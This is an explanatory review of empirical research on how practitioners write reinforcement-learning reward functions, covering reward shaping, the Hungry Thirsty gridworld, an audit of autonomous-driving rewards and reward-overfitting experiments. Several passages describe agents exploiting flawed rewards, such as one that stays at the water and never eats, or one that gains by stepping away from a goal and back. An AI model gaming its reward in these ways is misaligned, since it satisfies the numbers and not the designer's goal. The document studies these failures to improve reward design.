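# How practitioners write reward functions: what the empirical studies show

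## Reward functions, shaping, and why it matters how they are written

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct actions. After acting, the program receives a number, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. The rule that computes the reward is the reward function, which a person usually writes by hand.

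The program that learns is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each discrete time step, the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, such as a square on a grid or the speed and position of a car. It takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The reward function takes the old state s, the action a and the new state s', and returns a single number, r(s, a, s'). A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions.

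What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the whole run, with later rewards usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. With γ = 0.5, a reward only ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value, so the agent has almost no reason to work towards it. The discount factor is formally part of the task description, but Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that designers typically choose it to make learning workable, so in practice it acts as a setting of the algorithm.

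A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The learning algorithm is the procedure that improves the policy from experience. Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, which estimates the return to expect after taking that action there. After each step it corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a))

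Here max Q(s', a') is the largest entry for the new state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The designer's wishes enter this formula only through r, so if the reward function favours the wrong behaviour, a better algorithm will find that behaviour more reliably.

The designer has a measure of success in mind, called the task metric, such as whether the car arrived without a collision or the robot stacked the blocks. The most direct reward function copies this metric and gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. This sparse reward is easy to write and matches the goal, but a new agent acts more or less at random, and if it never reaches the goal, every reward is zero and it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore tend to replace sparse rewards with dense ones, which are nonzero on many steps. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving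 Reward Design in RL*, explain this preference by the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many earlier actions contributed to a late success, which frequent feedback makes easier.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards that hint at how to behave, in order to speed up learning. The agent receives the sum of a true reward, which measures the outcome, and a shaping reward, which encourages behavior the designer expects to lead to the desired outcome. The agent cannot tell the two apart. Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that when shaping rewards are added arbitrarily, the agent usually settles on a policy that is optimal for the combined reward but not for the original task.

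Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that shaping can look like an improvement because it speeds up learning, even when it lowers the best performance the agent could reach. A designer who watches only early training would not see that loss.

There is a safe way to do it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. The agent then trains on

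r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

so that it earns a bonus for moving to a more promising state and pays for moving to a less promising one. Wiewiora compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states. Climbing pays and descending costs, and no walk that comes back to where it began yields a net gain.

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy because the terms it adds cancel along a trajectory. With discounting, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so each step's positive term cancels against the next step's negative term. All that remains is −Φ(s₀) and a last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which shrinks towards zero as the run goes on. Every policy's return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), an amount fixed before the agent acts, and the policies keep their order. For runs without an end, Muslimani and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that potential-based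 shaping preserves the ranking of all probability distributions over trajectories if and only if those distributions share the same starting conditions.

When a run stops at a step limit, the potential of its final state can slightly bias the comparison between policies. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 200 steps, that potential still has a weight of about 0.13. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the run removes the bias.

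Wiewiora compared two Q-learners, one that trains with the shaping reward and one that trains without it but adds Φ(s) to its table entries before learning starts. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections at every step. They also behave identically under nearly all the usual ways of choosing an action, which depend only on the differences between entries in a state. A potential is thus equivalent to an initial guess about which states are good, which experience can overwrite. A bad potential can still make learning very slow, but it cannot change what the agent is learning to do.

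An arbitrary added term can change which policy is best. If the designer gives a bonus for being in a certain kind of state, the agent can collect it on every step it stays there, and nothing later cancels it. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, only potential-based terms are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Some other terms are harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to establish that case by case.

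### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

Several studies of reward design use the same small test problem. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) invented it in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* to ask what reward evolution would give an animal if evolution selects for one thing, which they call fitness, and the animal learns from another. Booth and colleagues adapted it for research on human designers. Muslimani and colleagues used it in a study with 11 practitioners, and *LiveTune* (2023), which presents a tool for changing settings during training, also uses it.

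In Booth and colleagues' version, the agent moves around a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid with walls between some squares. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and neither moves while the agent is learning. A run lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat, or drink. Eating works only at the food, and only when the agent is not thirsty. It removes hunger for only one step. Drinking works only at the water. An agent that is not thirsty becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks.

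The score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Thirst affects the score only by preventing the agent from eating. The best policy is to go to the water and drink when thirsty, and otherwise to go to the food and eat.

The designer sets the reward function by choosing four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The agent's position does not affect the reward. The table gives the four combinations with two examples: the sparse reward, which copies the score, and the best reward that Singh and colleagues found for their version of the problem.

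| Situation | Letter | Sparse reward | Best reward found by Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | a | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | b | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty only | c | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | d | 1 | 0.5 |

The right-hand column comes from a search over 3,240 reward functions on the 6 × 6 grid, where each agent lived one continuous life of 75,000 steps. Reward functions that were positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that an agent that never receives a negative reward explores too little. Every reward function that beat the best one ignoring thirst treated being hungry and thirsty as worse than being only hungry. The best gap between the rewards for those two states was only 0.04, and reward functions that made relief from thirst much more attractive produced agents that were seldom thirsty but ate less.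 So a reward that departs from the task metric can lead to a higher score on that metric, at least for a learner with limited time and a crude way of exploring, which is a reasonably good argument for shaping.

It is also easy to choose the four numbers badly. Because the agent must drink before it can eat, a designer might add half a point to the sparse reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which gives [0, 0.5, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues report that food and water on the 4 × 4 grid are three steps apart in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. In the hardest layout, assuming that moves never fail, an agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it becomes thirsty is free of thirst on about ten steps in eleven, so it collects about 0.45 per step and never eats. An agent that sets out for the food gets there before becoming thirsty with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and otherwise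 has to turn back without eating. Averaged over successful and failed trips, including the walk back, it collects about 0.42 per step. Staying at the water therefore earns more reward, even though it scores zero on the task metric.

In the easiest layout the agent reaches the food in time on 73% of trips and collects about 0.66 per step by going back and forth, so the same reward function produces the right behaviour. A designer who tested only that layout would see nothing wrong.

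A potential-based version of the same hint avoids this problem. Let Φ be 0.5 in every state without thirst and 0 in every state with it, and let γ be 0.99. Drinking when thirsty then gives a single reward of 0.495. Becoming thirsty again gives −0.5, and each step spent at the water without thirst gives −0.005. The agent is still encouraged to drink, but it no longer gains by staying at the water. The notation [a, b, c, d] cannot express this kind of hint, because it attaches rewards to situations, while a potential rewards changes between them. Adding the same constant to all four numbers of the sparse reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, preserves the optimal policy, but no other change to them is guaranteed to do so. Hungry Thirsty is therefore useful for studying how people shape rewards, because the right answer is known and people have only four numbers to choose.

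### Two claims about designers

Booth and colleagues open by quoting the advice in the standard reinforcement learning textbook that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Knox and colleagues quote nearly the same rule from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. If practitioners follow this rule, their rewards should resemble their task metrics, and they should use shaping rarely or only in safe forms.

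Some methods for inferring what a designer wanted also assume something about how people write reward functions. Inverse reward design, for example, treats the written reward as evidence about the designer's goal, not as the goal itself. To interpret that evidence, the method needs a designer model, which is an assumed probability that someone with a given goal would write a given reward function. If real designers choose their rewards differently, the inference can go wrong even if the rest of the method is careful.

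Both claims are about what people do, so they can be checked. For a long time few researchers had much reason to check them. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research reports results on established benchmarks with ready-made reward functions, while in a real application the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds. Evidence has since come from an audit of published reward functions for autonomous driving, computational experiments that train agents on thousands of different rewards, sessions in which researchers watched experts design a reward, controlled trials of tools meant to help designers, and reports of exploits, in which a trained system earned high reward in a way its designer did not want.

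## An audit of published reward functions for autonomous driving

Knox and colleagues read published reward functions for autonomous driving to find out whether designers follow the textbook advice. Driving is a good test because, unlike chess, it has no built-in measure of success. The designer has to decide how to weigh a quick, frightening drive against a slow, comfortable one.

The audit covers 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. Thirteen came from top-tier robotics and machine learning venues, and were all the papers on reinforcement learning for driving that could be found there when the audit began. The other six came from respected venues that focus more on driving. The audit tried to reconstruct the complete reward function and task for ten focus papers, which it describes as arbitrarily chosen. It did not do this for the other nine because the first ten had shown such a consistent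 pattern.

The auditors had to email researchers to reconstruct the ten reward functions. Only one paper, on a system called CIRL, fully described its reward function, its discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step. Emails filled most of the gaps in the other nine. The first author on the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator used in five of the ten papers, could only say that he suspected the discount factor was 0.99. The first author on a highway driving paper did not know how much simulated time one step represented.

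This sample supports conclusions only about published research, because a company's own reward function could enter it only if the company had described it in a paper. At least eight of the ten focus papers trained their cars in a simulator or a video game, where a crash hurts nobody. A company that puts cars on public roads has reasons to weigh crashes more heavily. It may also have other software that prevents collisions whatever the reward, or its rewards may be just as bad. Four of the five authors worked at Bosch, a large supplier to car makers, but they report nothing about the reward functions used there.

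### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues present their criticisms as eight sanity checks. Failing any of five checks means the reward function has a flaw, while failing one of the other three is only a reason to look more closely.

| Check | What counts as failing | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to drive, and nobody has shown them to be harmless | Flaw |
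| Preference ordering | Two drives get returns in the opposite order to the one people agree on | Flaw |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than not driving at a crash rate that people would refuse | Flaw |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained cars repeat unwanted behaviour that the reward pays for | Flaw |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no place in the reward | Flaw |
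| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Warning |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to make the agent perform better | Warning |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or of the task | Warning |

Knox and colleagues listed four flaws and four warnings in their preprint. In the journal version, which the table follows, they moved missing attributes to the flaws. The counts from the driving papers are the same in both versions.

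### Shaping in 13 of 19 papers

The audit confidently identified hints about how to drive in the reward functions of 13 of the 19 papers. Two more papers were arguable, and four had no such hints. The hints included penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead and having the turn signal on. Two papers gave bonuses, one for overtaking and one for keeping a larger distance from other vehicles. The behaviour each hint encourages usually goes with good driving, but it is easy to think of exceptions. For example, a car penalised for every lane change is discouraged from moving away when a pedestrian near its lane starts to behave unpredictably.

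Deciding what counts as a hint takes judgement. One of the two borderline papers rewarded the car for keeping to the right-hand lane when that lane was free. Some US states require drivers to keep right unless passing, so whether the term is a hint or a measure of lawful driving depends on the state.

A hint can also be too small to matter. The reward function in a paper on driving through a roundabout subtracted half the square of the steering angle, in radians, at every step. A car steering at 0.3 radians would lose 0.045 per step, while driving at the best speed earned it 5. The steering term probably did not change the best way through the roundabout. The check establishes only that nobody had ruled out harm.

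Eight of the 13 were focus papers. None of the eight separated its true reward from its shaping or discussed a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. Only two mentioned that they were using shaping, and only one described a bad effect. In that paper, Jaritz and colleagues trained a car in a racing game with a reward function that rewarded speed along the road and penalized distance from its middle. They reported that the car "will always try to remain in the track center", which kept it off the best line.

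Most of the eight also judged their trained cars by measures other than return, and only three reported return. Without the return, a reader who sees that a car crashes often cannot tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or succeeded in maximising a bad one.

### A crash halfway or a parked car

Comparing preference orderings requires no training. Knox and colleagues took two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They assumed that the car drove as well as possible up to the crash and added up the rewards for each trajectory without discounting.

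They could do this for nine of the ten focus papers, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. In seven of the nine, the crash had the higher return. They did not calculate returns for the papers outside the focus group but expected a similar proportion there.

| Task in the paper | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
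| Crossing an intersection with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving, the original CARLA paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving along a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | about 1,360 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

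Each paper has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row. The crash figure in the first row comes from that paper's reward formula. Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed, but the other results they report for that paper fit the larger penalty in the table.

All seven bad orderings arise because the reward for moving accumulates at every step, while the penalty for a collision applies once. CIRL's reward includes the car's speed in kilometres per hour, ten times a second. At 60 km/h this adds 60 per step, and the penalty for hitting another vehicle is 100, so the penalty cancels the reward from about a sixth of a second of driving. On the roundabout it cancels a fifth of a second's reward. The original CARLA reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and, if damage runs from 0 to 1 as the audit assumes, subtracts 0.00002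 for wrecking the car.

A crash ends the run, so the car loses any reward it would have earned afterwards, in addition to taking the penalty. This is why arriving earns more than crashing in every row. A car that can finish the route safely would still earn most by doing so, and the bad ordering does not imply that a perfect learner would seek out crashes. The ordering matters for a car that cannot yet drive safely, because it would earn more by setting off towards a certain crash than by staying parked.

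The two papers that pass this check are also the only two focus papers without shaping. Two papers are too few to establish a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that both reward functions penalize time and collisions and give no reward for movement, so a car cannot accumulate positive reward before crashing.

CIRL, the one paper that described its problem completely, is among the seven that fail. The audit's conjecture that incomplete descriptions go together with design problems cannot be tested on its sample, because nearly every paper in it has both.

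The audit exempts the racing game from road standards because nobody gets hurt in a video game and refusing to drive defeats the purpose of racing. Without the racing paper, the count is six of eight.

### How much risk a reward function accepts

A reward can put the crash below the parked car and still be far too lenient, if the gap is small. To measure this, Knox and colleagues used a standard idea from utility theory. Take a worst, a middle and a best outcome, and find the probability p at which the middle outcome is worth exactly as much as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. This is the indifference point:

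G(parked) = p · G(arrives) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Knox's 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* uses a reward that gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If p is the probability that a trip ends in arrival rather than a crash, driving has the same expected return as staying parked when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 5/6, or five arrivals for every crash. On a 1 km route, the five successful trips cover 5 km. If the crash happens halfway through its trip, driving breaks even at one crash per 5.5 km. In general, for a route of length L, the distance per crash is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L.

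If a car gets 10 for arriving, −50 for crashing and 0 for staying parked, it does better on average by driving than by staying parked whenever it crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Knox gives the example of a car that crashes on one trip in ten. Its expected return from driving is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function favors driving, although hardly anyone would get into that car.

The seven papers that fail the ordering check have no indifference point, because their reward functions rank driving above parking even if every trip ends in a crash. Of the other two, the intersection paper has its indifference point at p = 0.835, which is 0.11 km per collision on a route of about 20 m. The paper on driving through a crowd has its indifference point at p = 0.962, which is 1.02 km per collision on a route of 40 m.

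Knox and colleagues compared these distances with how far 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, the age group with the worst record, drive between police-reported collisions. They also estimated the distance for drunk drivers of that age by multiplying the teenagers' risk by 37, a published figure for drivers at or above 0.08 blood alcohol. They chose these two groups as very rough bounds on what society accepts, since the law allows sober 16-year-olds to drive and forbids anyone to drive drunk. Even under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

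The comparison is crude, as the authors acknowledge. In the two papers that passed, the car drives where collisions are likely, while the human figures average over all roads, including long empty ones, and leave out small bumps that nobody reports to the police. The route lengths are also estimates. But these differences would have to add up to a factor of 2,000 to explain the gap, and the results look bad even without converting to kilometres. The crossing car breaks even at about one crash in six attempts and the crowd-driving car at about one in 26.

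The same numbers also matter for a car that drives well. In the intersection paper, each 0.2-second step carries a penalty of 0.01, so waiting one second carries a penalty of 0.05. Crashing halfway scores 10.9 less than arriving. Without discounting, a car would earn more reward by entering a second sooner as long as this added fewer than about one crash in 220 crossings, a risk most people would not take to save a second.

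### The case for lenient penalties

A reasonable objection is that a designer who penalizes crashes very heavily may get a car that doesn't move. Suppose the designer in Knox's example wants the car only to match the drunk teenager, who has very roughly one collision per 2,000 km by the audit's figures. On a 1 km route, the return for a crash would have to be about −20,000 instead of −50. A beginner that crashes on half its trips would then average about −10,000 per trip, against 0 for staying parked. The algorithm would correctly favor staying parked, so the car would get no practice. On this view, the lenient penalties in the published rewards make learning possible.

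Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest two ways to avoid it. Training can start with a policy that already drives tolerably well, or with a small collision penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" also argues that a fixed lenient penalty does not solve the problem it is meant to solve, because the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives. In Knox's example, if the car arrives on half its trips, driving beats parking as long as the crash penalty is below 10. That limit rises to 90 if the car arrives on nine trips in ten, and to 990 if it arrives on 99 in a hundred. A penalty that suits a beginner is therefore far too low for a competent driver. The paper treats the true reward as part of the task's definition, which should not change with the driver's skill. A penalty that rises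 during training is a form of shaping, and since it ends at the true value, the best policy at the end is the one the designer wanted.

This seems right in principle, but the audit contains no evidence that a car can learn from a reward that passes its checks, and leaves that test to future work. There is also a practical difficulty, because many algorithms clip rewards, which means that they cut off values outside a fixed range. Knox warns about a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the range runs from −1 to 1, the collision penalty becomes −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

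### Loopholes, omissions and overlaps

The driving papers contained no obvious loopholes, such as one that lets an agent collect the same reward repeatedly by going in circles. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers find these loopholes by trial and error and fix them before publishing. Subtler loopholes can survive, and Knox and colleagues count Jaritz's centre-hugging race car as one. To look for them, they suggest taking a trajectory with the suspicious behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

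"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" lists eight things that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. All ten focus papers left out at least one. They most often included time, collisions and progress. The paper describes this exercise as highly subjective, and it is probably the least damaging of the audit's results. A simulated car has no passengers and burns no fuel, so a researcher comparing algorithms can sensibly ignore both. Leaving them out becomes a fault when somebody wants to use the reward on a real car, because a reward that ignores passengers' experience may do nothing to discourage jerky braking.

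Adding terms to fill the gaps can make them overlap. If a reward has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, a dented bumper counts twice. Deleting either would leave a gap, because the collision penalty also covers injured people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" suggests splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects and damage to the car, then dropping the last because the repair penalty already covers it.

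### What a better reward would need

Knox and colleagues also tried to write parts of a good driving reward, with little success. The obvious measure of progress is the fraction of the route covered at each step, which adds up to 1 over a complete trip. This measure gives the same expected score to a service that always drops its passengers halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they begin. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second service for their own commutes. How much a passenger loses by getting out early depends on what they need at the destination, and the car's data usually doesn't show whether someone is going to the pharmacy for urgent medicine or for a snack.

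Obeying the law was even harder to put a value on. Fines are measured in money, while court appearances and prison are measured in time, and neither measure includes an offence's harm to other people. Passengers could rate their comfort after each ride, but "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" suggests that it might be better to observe whether they use the service again.

One way to combine such terms is to express them all in money, which removes the need to invent weights. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60 in the reward function. The authors found this conversion easier than they had expected, but they knew of no driving system that had used such a reward.

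Regulators' measures do not supply a ready-made answer either. California requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A cautious safety driver who takes over early lowers this number but raises the number of miles per collision. Each measure covers only two of the eight entries on the paper's list.

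By 2024 the advice was more definite, though nobody had yet validated it. Knox told his audience that "there are no best practices" for designing rewards and sketched some. The designer should first pick the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, and find a measure of each that adds up correctly over the steps of a run. The designer should then combine these measures in a weighted sum and adjust the weights until the reward ranks outcomes, including gambles between outcomes, as the designer does. Any shaping should go in a separate function, and the designer should plot both the true return and the shaped return during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return stalls, the shaping is misleading the agent.

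He also recommends rewards whose totals have a plain meaning. In a small grid with a goal square, a reward of −1 per step makes the return minus the number of steps taken to reach the goal. If the reward is instead 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, the return is the number of steps taken towards the goal. An agent then gets a higher return by repeatedly stepping away and coming back than by finishing, even though the two rewards seem to describe the same task.

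Discounting can also undo a carefully chosen penalty. Driving simulations often use steps of a tenth of a second, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses 90% of its value in 23 seconds. CIRL used 0.9, which shortens this to 2.2 seconds. At 60 km/h, a collision about 37 m ahead then counts for a tenth of its penalty. Knox advises leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends, and treating the algorithm's discount factor as a separate setting. He and James MacGlashan also presented a workshop paper, *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives*, in July 2024.

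### How the designers arrived at their rewards

A published reward function does not show how its designer chose the numbers, so Knox and colleagues asked the designers. Those of eight focus papers replied, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent with it, and changed the weights or the terms until the agent's behaviour satisfied them. The practice extends beyond driving. Knox reports that 92% of 24 expert practitioners in a later survey had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

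The eight replies are short accounts given after the fact, and they leave out how many versions each designer tried and what each change was meant to fix. They do show that the agent's performance influenced the reward. Knox and colleagues object to this on principle, because the definition of a problem should not change to suit one candidate solution. They also worry that a reward tuned to one algorithm and one length of training may work less well with others, and designers probably train for longer once they have settled on a final version. If a paper then uses that reward to compare several algorithms, the one used for tuning has an unfair advantage.

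*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* accepts trial and error in two cases. First, a designer may tune a shaping reward this way if it is separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the solution and doesn't change the problem. Second, a designer may change the true reward after watching a trained car and realising that the original idea of good driving was incomplete, for instance because the car brakes so late that it would frighten its passengers. Changing the reward to make the car learn faster is acceptable only if the change goes into the separate shaping reward.

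Trial and error can thus improve or damage a reward function, depending on why the designer makes each change, and the finished formula does not show which happened. When they published the audit, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards this way.

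## Computational experiments: does a reward tuned for one learner work for another?

Knox and colleagues worried that a reward tuned by trial and error might suit only the algorithm its designer used. Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld where an agent must drink before it can eat. They trained agents with thousands of reward functions, then changed the learner and checked whether the same rewards still worked well.

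### What an overfit reward is

The idea of overfitting comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones than a model with a looser fit would. In reward overfitting, the reward function takes the place of the model, and learning contexts take the place of the examples. A learning context is an algorithm, its settings and an environment, which is everything needed to train an agent except the reward.

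Let M be the task metric, and let E[M | r, D] be the average score on M of agents trained with reward r in learning contexts drawn from D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a small set of contexts D₁ if there is some other reward r₂ for which both of these hold:

E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

Here D is the wider range of contexts. Reward r₁ beats r₂ where the designer tuned r₁, but loses to r₂ over D.

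Whether a reward is overfit therefore depends on the choice of D. If a designer will only use the contexts in D₁, D and D₁ are the same, the two inequalities contradict each other, and no reward can be overfit. If a researcher publishes a reward for others to use, D is very wide.

### The set-up

Booth and colleagues tested three hypotheses, each stronger than the one before. The first was that some rewards do well in one learning context (for example, in the top quarter) and badly in another. The second was that the best reward in one context is not the best in another. The third was that how rewards rank in one context is unrelated to how they rank in another.

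To get a large set of rewards, they let each of the four numbers [a, b, c, d] take one of nine values: 0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 and ±1. They then dropped the rewards that pay at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for either situation without hunger, because an agent trained with one of these would stand at the water and drink. They report that 5,196 rewards remained. (Applied as written, the rule would leave 3,996 of the 6,561 combinations, so the filter they ran was probably looser.)

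They trained ten Q-learning agents with each reward for 2,000 runs of 200 steps and added up the task metric over all of training. A reward that teaches the right behaviour quickly therefore scores higher than one that teaches it slowly, even if the agents end up equally good. They repeated this with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25.

They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN is Q-learning with a network in place of the table and a correction that keeps its estimates from drifting upwards. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and PPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update. Training one such agent takes 3 to 11 minutes, so running the full set would have taken roughly one to three years of computing. Booth and colleagues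 instead used 107 rewards from their study of 30 people designing rewards by hand. Each of these rewards produces the right behaviour at least when food and water are close together. Each agent trained for 5,000 runs.

### Rewards that work with one learner and fail with another

The best-supported result is that some rewards work well for one learner and poorly for another. Agents trained with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] collected about 94,000 points of the task metric over training with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 12,600 with 0.99. Booth and colleagues picked this reward out of thousands because its gap was among the largest. A gap chosen that way is usually partly luck, so they trained 1,000 new agents in each setting, and the figures above come from those agents.

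The reverse also happened. The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], which is close to the best one Singh and colleagues found, scored about 99,000 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 10,000 with 0.5. This reward makes being only hungry slightly worse than being hungry and thirsty, so after a drink the agent gets slightly less reward on every step until it reaches the food. With a discount factor of 0.5 and food at least five steps away, as on the 6 × 6 grid, the food is discounted too heavily to make up for that, and the agent does better by staying thirsty. Here the discount factor changed which behaviour the reward favours, as well as how fast the agent learned it.

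The most striking difference between algorithms came from the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], which scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. That is about 46 steps without hunger in each 200-step run for DDQN, but only about one such step in every 47 runs for A2C, so the A2C agents had learned essentially nothing. When Booth and colleagues trained 30 new agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. This ninefold difference is statistically significant but far smaller than the roughly 2,000-fold difference in the first comparison, so averages over ten agents are evidently very noisy here.

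The best reward also changed with every change of setting, and in five of the six comparisons between algorithms. In the sixth, between PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards for both was [0, 0, 1, 1], the plain task metric.

Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 is nearly another exception. Its best reward out of 5,196 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. It contains no hint about thirst, although Singh and colleagues had found that such a hint helped. Their agents had 75,000 steps of experience, while these had 400,000. The extra experience may have made the hint unnecessary, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

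A reward that is not the best for a given learner can still score close to the best. At a discount factor of 0.99, the reward that ranked second for 0.5 scored only about 5% below the best reward, while the one that ranked first for 0.5 scored almost 40% below it.

### How well the rankings agree

To compare whole rankings, Booth and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of rewards and ask whether the two learning contexts put the pair in the same order. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs:

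τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that both contexts rank in the same order, and D, in this formula only, is the number they rank in opposite orders. If one context ranks three rewards X, Y, Z and another ranks them X, Z, Y, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 1/3. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The paper uses tau-b, a version that also corrects for ties.

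| Rewards | Learning contexts compared | τ | Share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 50% |
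| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |

The last column converts τ into a percentage, ignoring ties. If a designer knows which of two rewards did better with a learning rate of 0.25, their guess about which does better at 0.05 will be right 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Booth and colleagues go too far in concluding that the rankings are largely uncorrelated. Among the algorithms, only the comparison of PPO and A2C is statistically significant, and a test that fails to find a correlation does not show that there is none. With 107 rewards, chance alone moves τ by about 0.13 in either direction, so the result for PPO and DDQN is compatible with a small positive correlation, though hardly with one as high as 0.3. For the settings of Q-learning, three of the four correlations are significantly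 different from zero, so those rankings are related, but only very weakly, which is still a problem for a designer who wants to reuse a reward.

Noise probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Each score is an average over ten agents, and food and water can be anywhere from 5 to 16 steps apart on the 6 × 6 grid. If a second batch of ten agents in the same learning context would produce a rather different ranking, τ would be low even for a reward that transferred perfectly. All ten reported correlations compare different contexts, so they don't measure how much a ranking would change if the experiment were repeated in the same context.

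The comparison also included rewards that few designers would write. Only 876 of the combinations on the grid, or about one in six of those tested, rate both situations without hunger above both situations with it. The rest include [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], which gives an agent that has just eaten and become thirsty the same penalty as one that is starving. Tau counts every pair equally, so the order of two terrible rewards affects it as much as the order of the two best. Agreement among sensible rewards could be higher than agreement across the whole set.

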